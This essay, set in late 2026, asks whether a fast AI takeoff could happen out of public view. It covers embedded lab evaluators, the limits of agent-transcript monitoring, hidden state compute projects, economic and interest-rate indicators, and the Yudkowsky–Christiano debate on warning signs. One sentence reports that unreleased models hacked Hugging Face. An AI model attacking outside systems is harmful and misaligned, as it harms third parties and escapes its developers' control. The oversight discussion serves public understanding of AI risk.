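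### How long it takes the public to find out

Outsiders have this estimate because Anthropic let METR in. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its staff didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence might help other developers move faster.

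The public version of a company's report can leave out important details. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

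METR published that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it refers to. With the same delay, the public could learn of three such findings during an intelligence explosion that lasted a year, but if it lasted three months, the first would come after it had ended.

Outside evaluators used to have even less freedom. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Since then, evaluators have started working inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which admits that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs, announced a plan for this in September. On 15 October, the company gave six METR staff access like its own employees', comparing them to the examiners that regulators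 station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous speedup within days, which should shorten the delay considerably. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there because the companies agreed to it. There is also more activity than people can read. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week for a closer look and passes about 50 to people. Evaluators who relied on those 50 could miss something the system overlooked.

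The companies' published figures also help, as long as the companies keep publishing them. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee its agents, and how it divides its computation. A sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research might be one of the first visible effects of an intelligence explosion. Someone still has to check the reasoning based on these figures. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

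Staff can also warn the public, and companies have less control over them. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher named Marks resigned in September and spoke publicly about the risks, adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Mills's sources were also willing to describe the unreleased models. It would be hard to keep thousands of employees quiet about a takeoff that frightened many of them. It might be easier if only a few dozen people knew, as in *AI 2027*, and easier still if they were excited rather than frightened.

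Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about their risks. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Accidents can also expose a hidden model. Unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and an attack on another company's systems is hard to keep secret.

### Could a state hide a large computing project?

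A government could publish no risk reports and forbid its researchers to talk, but it would still need chips and electricity. A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, would occupy about 145,000 data-centre chips for a hundred days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost over $4 billion. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would use about 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes use.

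*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ways to look for unauthorised data centres in another country without its cooperation, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. A project as large as the one above would leave traces that most of these methods could pick up. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are being used to serve customers, train a model or run a million AI researchers. To find out, outsiders would need inspections or chips that report on their own use, and both require the host country's consent.

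The Manhattan Project is the best-known precedent for a huge secret research project. It employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also suspected an American bomb project in 1942 because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. By that standard, frontier AI companies' growing secrecy about their methods is a warning sign, although commercial rivalry explains it just as well.

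*AI 2027* describes a similar scenario in which China gathers its best researchers and almost half of its AI computation in one collective, with a giant data centre at the world's largest nuclear power plant. Foreign governments would probably notice such a complex and could estimate its capacity. They would find it much harder to estimate the ability of the model inside, especially if most of its progress came from better algorithms.

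A rival's intelligence service might learn of a takeoff long before the public did, and its government would then have to decide whether to tell anyone. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, and President Truman announced the test about three weeks later. Other countries could not detect an AI crossing a dangerous threshold this way, because it would leave no debris.

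## How transformed does the world look at the end of 2026?

Outsiders can see what public AI models do and whether the economy is changing, though they can't see every model the companies have built. Several writers predicted what we would see as a takeoff approached, so anyone can now compare their predictions with what has happened.

### Mathematics and freelance work

Vinge expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, and few jobs are higher-level than mathematical research. In December 2026 a LessWrong author, djbinder, published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so the pace was 16 times the record. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which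 a fast search can find without much insight, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report *Why would you ruin your career?* That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A hobbyist could hardly have paid for that many agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

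Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. The Remote Labor Index tests messier work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model. That model still fails on almost three projects in five, so somebody needs to check its work.

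Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and in October Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The trouble he foresaw for artists is hard to measure.

Vinge thought a halt in hardware progress would be evidence against a singularity, but hardware is still improving. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles every two years, which cuts the cost of computation by about 29% a year. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but hardware progress seems to have slowed and looks far from finished.

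### Jobs, customers and profits

Unemployment is harder to interpret. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. That gap is only about 1% of American jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than because they laid people off, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but the estimate depends on how long the old trend would have continued without AI.

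Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms and ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. By April 2026, that left this age group with about 12% fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed.

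Young people's employment has done worst in jobs where users hand whole tasks to AI, with no such pattern where they work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But researchers in Denmark found the same difference between age groups and no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another team found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Several studies, including one by the Budget Lab at Yale, find no effect on total employment. However, workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample, so their employment could fall sharply without changing the total much.

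Businesses are adopting AI at different rates. A quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing, over 60% do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* describes a different survey, in which the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025.

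Profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. AI may still be useful to the other 63%, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition may pass the savings to customers through lower prices. But this result would be surprising if AI were already transforming most businesses.

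### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus wanted to know whether the American economy was approaching a singularity of its own, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. He pointed out that ever-cheaper computation doesn't guarantee this, because people can't eat electronic output. What matters is how easily firms can replace workers and other inputs with computers. In his model, output grows at the rate

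g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

where α is capital's share of income, g(K) is the growth in the amount of capital, g(A) is the growth in its quality and g(L) is the growth in labour. Suppose that labour doesn't grow, and that the amount and quality of capital together grow by 25% a year. Output then grows by 10% a year if α is 40%, and by 20% if α is 80%. If computers can easily replace labour, α itself rises, so growth keeps accelerating. In one of his simulations, it went off the chart after about 70 years.

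Nordhaus drew six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The first was the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is above one, firms switch to machines so much when machines get cheaper that they spend more on them in total. He found that it was close to one but could not tell whether it was above or below.

Productivity growth should also rise, but it had peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income should climb towards 100%. It was rising by almost half a percentage point a year in his fastest estimate, but at that rate it would take until about 2100 to go from around 40% to 80%.

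If a singularity were approaching, the ratio of capital to output should rise at an increasing rate, but it had been falling slowly. Computers, software and other information capital should also make up a growing share of all capital. Their share was growing, but at a pace that put the singularity more than a century away. Finally, Nordhaus checked whether official statistics were missing a boom. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, industries that use them should have had an unexplained rise in productivity. He found no broad rise of this kind.

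Two tests were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. He also thought that if workers ever lost nearly all their share of income, the change "will flash warning signals" and give people time to prepare.

That confidence depends on the model. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model assumes that machines gradually replace labour but don't speed up research. An AI that improved itself in a data centre would break this assumption, and could do so before any of the six series moved. The tests can therefore detect an economic transformation under way, but they can't rule out a fast takeoff.

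### The tests run again

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is the newest version of Nordhaus's tests and follows twelve American indicators. It keeps his tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because good data on them don't come out regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because economists can't be sure whether a singularity would raise or lower it. Machines that build better machines might make each unit of capital so productive that the ratio falls, so Nordhaus's negative result on this test may never have been evidence against a singularity.

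For each indicator, the researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate how it would have varied around its 2010 level. They call the latest value mild evidence of transformation if it is higher than 80% of the simulations, and strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. On 1 July 2026 they rated six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Two months earlier, before real interest rates moved up a category, the count had been seven, three and two.

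Six of the twelve indicators reach mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. This is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because several indicators measure closely related things and the method deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before ChatGPT. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, but output and total energy use are not.

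Productivity is the most disputed case. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and he believed the benefits of AI were starting to appear. KfW Research (2026) gives a lower figure of 2.2% for 2025, after 2.3% in 2024, and leaves open whether AI or the business cycle was responsible. The tracker from the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs still shows no break in productivity growth. Even if the higher figure is right, growth may have jumped to a higher level without continuing to accelerate, a distinction stressed by a commenter on Harris's summary of a sceptical paper about the singularity. Two good years are too few to show continuing acceleration.

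AI could also be making people better off in ways that output figures don't include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI gave Americans $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. That is a lot for a new product but only about half a percent of American output, so including it would not turn ordinary growth into explosive growth. World output is still growing at roughly 3% a year, far below the 19% needed to double it in four years.

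### What lenders and investors expect

Financial market prices depend on what people expect, so they might show a takeoff coming before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People have little reason to save for twenty years from now if they expect to be ten times richer by then, and no reason if they expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save and more want to borrow, lenders can charge higher interest.

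In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, m is the chance of extinction each year, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Take ρ as 1% and γ as 1. With growth of 2% and no danger, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for AI that transforms the economy, makes it 31%. Growth of 2% and a 10% yearly chance of extinction makes it 13%. Uncertainty about any of these outcomes would make the rise smaller.

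Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates to whether investors expect transformative AI. Rapid growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would also lower share prices. Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. In an earlier online post, they had pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

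Estimates of the American natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To test whether AI was the reason, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in four estimates during the three-day windows around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, when they should have risen if AI were pushing the natural rate up. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and news from the central bank explained none of it.

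*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found a similar response in long-term government bond yields around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple economic model, this implies that the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points.

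The first reading is hard to believe because, if the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth rich countries normally have. Other economists have explained how good news about AI could lower yields without lowering growth. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains can go to owners of risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to end up poorer.

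The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* covers work by Howard Kung and colleagues suggesting that AI could improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised the idea of the singularity, made a bolder version of that claim in 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his prediction that America's mountain of debt would "seem like a molehill by 2040".

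According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fall when a company releases a closed model and rise when one publishes its weights. Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Because the direction of the effect is so disputed, we can't tell from today's rates whether investors expect a takeoff, but a jump to 10% or more would be evidence that they do.

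Companies' spending is easier to interpret. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the planned spending makes sense if a boom would multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. The spending is a large bet on AI becoming more useful, but a firm could make it without expecting superhuman machines.

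### The signs side by side

| Proposed by | What they expected | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Machines take over higher and higher-level work | 32 of the 100 most-discussed mathematics problems solved in six months; 41.3% of freelance projects done to a professional standard | Present |
| Vinge | True technological unemployment | 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the old trend predicts, cause uncertain | Partly present |
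| Vinge | Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products weekly | Present |
| Vinge | Hardware levels off, if no singularity is coming | Chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years | Absent |
| Hanson | A large AI industry with many paying customers | A quarter of US firms use AI; 37% of companies surveyed report any effect on profit | Partly present |
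| Nordhaus | Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to one in data to about 2015; no regular update | Unclear |
| Nordhaus | Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.2% to 2.7% in the US in 2025, against an earlier average of 1.4% | Partly present |
| Nordhaus | Capital's share of income climbs towards 100% | Still rising along its old trend | Partly present |
| Nordhaus | Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly in data to about 2015; direction now disputed | Absent |
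| Nordhaus | Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software and research share rising; computing equipment back at its share of the early 2000s | Partly present |
| Nordhaus | Statistics miss a productivity boom | Unpaid-for value to US users of about 0.5% of output | Partly present |
| Chow and colleagues | A large rise in real interest rates | Natural rate up about one point since 2020, but down around AI news | Absent |
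| Christiano | World output doubles in four years, before it first doubles in one | Growth of roughly 3% a year | Absent |

### Which theory expected this?

The warning signs that depend on what AI can do have arrived, but those that depend on the whole economy are faint or missing. This is compatible with Christiano's slow takeoff if superhuman AI is still ten or twenty years away, but fits it badly if superhuman AI is two or three years away.

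Yudkowsky's main scenario and *AI 2027* fit better, because both combine astonishing AI with a largely ordinary economy. But the slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect fits just as well.

Ordinary growth does little to separate these views, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose somebody considered three theories equally likely: a takeoff soon with no economic warning, a slow spread over decades, and an imminent takeoff with AI transforming the economy well beforehand. If the chance of ordinary growth in 2026 was 90% under the first theory, 95% under the second and 30% under the third, their probabilities would now be about 42%, 44% and 14%. The third theory has lost more than half its support, but the first two are still almost equally likely, and they call for opposite preparations.

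The results in mathematics favour an early takeoff somewhat more, because a takeoff requires AI that can do original research, and few people can still doubt that AI does some of it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that invention would be slow.

The record is clearer about where these advances came from. One of the world's richest AI companies ran the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and another has the top score on freelance work. Hanson expected a visible industry with many customers, and it now exists. A small team in a basement, like the one Yudkowsky described in 2011, may exist too, but none of these advances came from it.

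Whether the world is already recognisably in a singularity depends on where one looks. Mathematicians can see that an old trend has broken, but someone who follows only wages, prices and growth could reasonably think AI is another useful technology. If agents can complete nearly all the freelance projects in a year or two but hardly any more companies report higher profits, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly organisations change will look much stronger. That evidence would still not show what the same agents were doing inside the companies that built them.

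## Would people recognise the signs and act in time?

The signs that have arrived so far help only if people conclude from them that a takeoff may be near and then act usefully. The fourth premise is that people would do both. Yudkowsky argued against it in 2013, in reply to Christiano's forecast that people would expect human-level AI before it arrived.

### After event W

Yudkowsky objected to predictions that after event W, everyone will see that proposition X is true, and so will endorse Y and agree with the predictor about policy Z. Any of these steps can fail. If each of the three steps after W has a 70% chance of happening given the one before it, the chance that people agree on Z after W is only about 34%.

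The hope was that AI programs would improve until everyone realised real AI was coming and took its safety seriously. Yudkowsky expected most people to see no difference between the latest breakthrough and two older ones, the victories of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and of IBM's Watson over Ken Jennings at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. He thought people who talked about robot overlords would keep doing so, and people who worried about jobs would use the news to argue for the basic income they already wanted. A few more young scientists might see the point, but politicians would cite the breakthrough to support policies that already had backing.

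He compared this with a real case. When the US Federal Reserve created huge amounts of money after the financial crisis, some people predicted runaway inflation. Inflation was below its usual trend, but members of Congress kept worrying about it.

Chess shows why a breakthrough can leave opinions unchanged. Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might even get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won, most people concluded, correctly, that chess needed less general intelligence than Hofstadter thought, instead of deciding that machines were close to it. Yudkowsky later pointed out that this will keep happening, because AI's first impressive achievements tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. It is reasonable to discount each achievement a little, but someone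 who dismisses every one completely will never recognise a warning sign.

Christiano answered that, as far as he knew, people had foreseen every big economic effect of a technology well in advance. He meant that a smart person who knew the field would have found a huge effect plausible and could have estimated its size. For AI, he claimed only a few years' warning. He thought it would be enough if AI researchers, and the powerful people who listen to them, saw human-level AI coming and tried in good faith to limit the harm, even if the public never adopted Yudkowsky's views. Almost everyone wants people to stay in control of the world, so he thought they would share the main goal.

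Yudkowsky brought up atomic weapons and asked whether their surprise didn't count just because commercial nuclear power came 13 years later. He said AI's main effect might be more like the bomb than the power plant. Christiano admitted that this was a good example for Yudkowsky, and an unusually extreme one. But he said that the bomb took many years to build and that people who knew the field understood the prospect, although wartime secrecy kept them from telling others. He also questioned whether the first bombs were much more destructive than ordinary bombing. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 supports his point, since it killed roughly as many people as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima five months later.

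Physicists had years of warning that never reached the people of Hiroshima. For AI, a warning that reaches only experts may be enough if a few companies and governments can make a takeoff safe, but not if that takes a treaty that voters in many countries support. Another participant in the exchange expected about as much warning as Christiano did, between a few years and a decade, and still didn't think it would be enough.

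### Smoke in the room

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also gives a psychological reason to expect people to wait too long. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

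Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm, and the others take this as a sign that all is well. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone has heard it, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, and so on. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He predicted that AI would have no such alarm until AI as capable as people was already running. There would be earlier signs, but people would always be able to dispute them.

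He also doubted that experts would predict the date correctly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less than those inside it, so their sense of how hard the problem is is weak evidence of how close the project has come.

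One reader of the essay offered a simple model of how this can happen without anybody being foolish. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if AI depends on a single lucky insight, forecasts of the time remaining won't get shorter as the insight approaches.

The expected wait for AI gets shorter with each breakthrough if people can count the remaining steps. Suppose AI needs four breakthroughs, one after another, and the next one always has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The expected wait is 20 years at the start and 5 years once three of them have arrived. But Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how many are left, so people are about as uncertain after each breakthrough as they were before it.

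He had tested the confidence of some experts himself, at a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AI as capable as people was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One predicted that no program would score 80% to 90% on the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50% to 60%, and a few months later somebody reached about 70%.

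Survey results also suggest that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, though less clearly than Yudkowsky thought. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would overtake people. One group, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, collectively gave an even chance within 44 years. Another group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave an even chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded from the gap that they were making up numbers. But the second group had first given dates for several particular occupations, and may have felt that the date for all occupations had to be well after the latest of these.

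### Do people need an alarm?

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) agrees that fear of looking foolish makes people too slow to act, but argues that fire alarms don't work the way he says, even for fires. In one filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks people who do leave often go because someone in authority expects them to, or because they can't stand the noise. Alarms also alert people to fires they hadn't noticed, for instance when they are asleep.

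She thinks concern normally builds up. Somebody says that something smells odd, somebody else agrees, and a third person gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and bans followed, but only because smaller groups had already become worried and investigated. Scientists also agreed on limits to risky genetic experiments after a few of them had raised the alarm despite opposition. Hiroshima comes closer than most events to a fire alarm for the whole world, but Japan still hadn't surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

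A reader replied that alarms may well be rare for most dangers, and that this could still be very bad. Common knowledge takes effort to create, so it won't exist where nobody has made that effort. Grace's discussion of real alarms suggests a way to create it. A rule that everyone must leave when the bell rings takes no courage to write, because it is written long before any fire. AI companies have tried something similar by deciding in advance which abilities would oblige them to take stronger precautions. But Anthropic both wrote its threshold for dramatic acceleration and decides whether it has crossed it, and by autumn 2026 outsiders were already arguing about whether it had. A threshold that only the company can declare crossed is better than none, but it doesn't create common knowledge.

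Yudkowsky tells people who are uncertain to act now, because they will feel just as uncertain until it is too late. Grace tells them to keep reading the evidence and to correct for the tendency to stay calm when other people are around. Her advice works as long as people respond to the evidence faster than it builds up.

### Leaders who know and can't agree

In *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made a forecast somewhere between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. He expected policymakers and funders to start responding once prestigious AI scientists said publicly that human-level AI was plausibly two to six decades away. They had begun to respond to CFCs in the late 1970s and to global warming in the late 1980s. But because AI invites arms races and is harder to handle than either global warming or nuclear security, he thought leaders would generally know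 it was coming and still fail to fund the necessary work or coordinate well enough. He expected the wider public to think "all kinds of random stuff for random reasons".

Christiano commented that educated people would have little trouble telling Watson from AI that was disrupting the economy, unless there was a sudden jump between the two. Muehlhauser thought there was a small but worrying chance that AI would arrive "out of nowhere", just as mathematicians sometimes suddenly prove a theorem after decades of failure.

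A parable on LessWrong makes a darker case by retelling the history of nuclear fission as if it would happen 70 years from now. The author admits in the last paragraph that it happened 70 years ago. In the story, a country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards) invents a technology that could improve every part of the economy, and uses an early version abroad, destroying whole cities. A hostile rival in the East will soon have the technology too. A world-famous genius, who represents John von Neumann, proposes an ultimatum that the rival accept inspections or face destruction. Others suggest a treaty or an international agency. The politicians have years to choose but do nothing that matters, and the rival succeeds in half the time that experts had predicted.

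Readers corrected the parable's history. Von Neumann seems to have wanted a surprise attack, not an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did propose an ultimatum, but as a way to create a world government. Another reader pointed out that inspecting every laboratory, and destroying anyone who refused, would have meant conquering the world. The United States also had too few bombs to be sure of winning. The parable therefore presents it as a failure that leaders didn't adopt a plan that might have been worse than the arms race.

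It also understates what they did. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Governments later agreed on treaties that limited the spread of the weapons and cut the stockpiles. So the case fits Muehlhauser's forecast quite well. Everybody knew about the danger after atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, but the great powers still needed more than twenty years to agree on a treaty against the spread of the weapons.

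### Did people change their minds?

Many events in 2025 and 2026 were candidates for event W. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast progress well.

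The largest error was about mathematics, and it resembles Fermi's. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI solved one in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years and was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. AI had reached 94% by September.

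People did better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict AI results on five tests. The median forecast was right or fairly close on four of them, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On the fifth, a test of hacking, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment yet. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. A public that can predict AI progress a year ahead will get some warning, but not the decades that unhurried reform of large institutions takes.

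Many of those who had been wrong then changed their minds. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, based on a regular survey, found in spring 2026 that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a clear example of reasoning from W to X. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The evidence from inside Anthropic influenced him, but the speed of progress in mathematics impressed him most. Critics had replied that AI could prove theorems but couldn't ask deep new questions.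 Patel answered that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, because companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much care about theory for its own sake.

People who looked at the same evidence disagreed. One reader who uses AI at work every day wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all" (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). In 2014, a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay predicted that experts' dates would converge once human-level AI was near, but they haven't. In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They meant an explosion that yields AI more competent than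 any human expert. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Either experts are as confused as Yudkowsky said they would be, or human-level AI isn't near. But his argument leaves out that people can agree on parts of the response before they agree on the probability. In the debate, the two men agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% hardly matters for what to do, because either figure is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

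Christiano has become much less confident that people will respond well. In 2013 he expected AI researchers and leaders to see human-level AI coming and make a reasonable attempt to deal with it. In November 2026, when he was on OpenAI's board but speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that our methods for assessing and governing the risks are probably too immature to catch problems and respond properly. If so, experts did see it coming, as he predicted, but this helped less than he had hoped.

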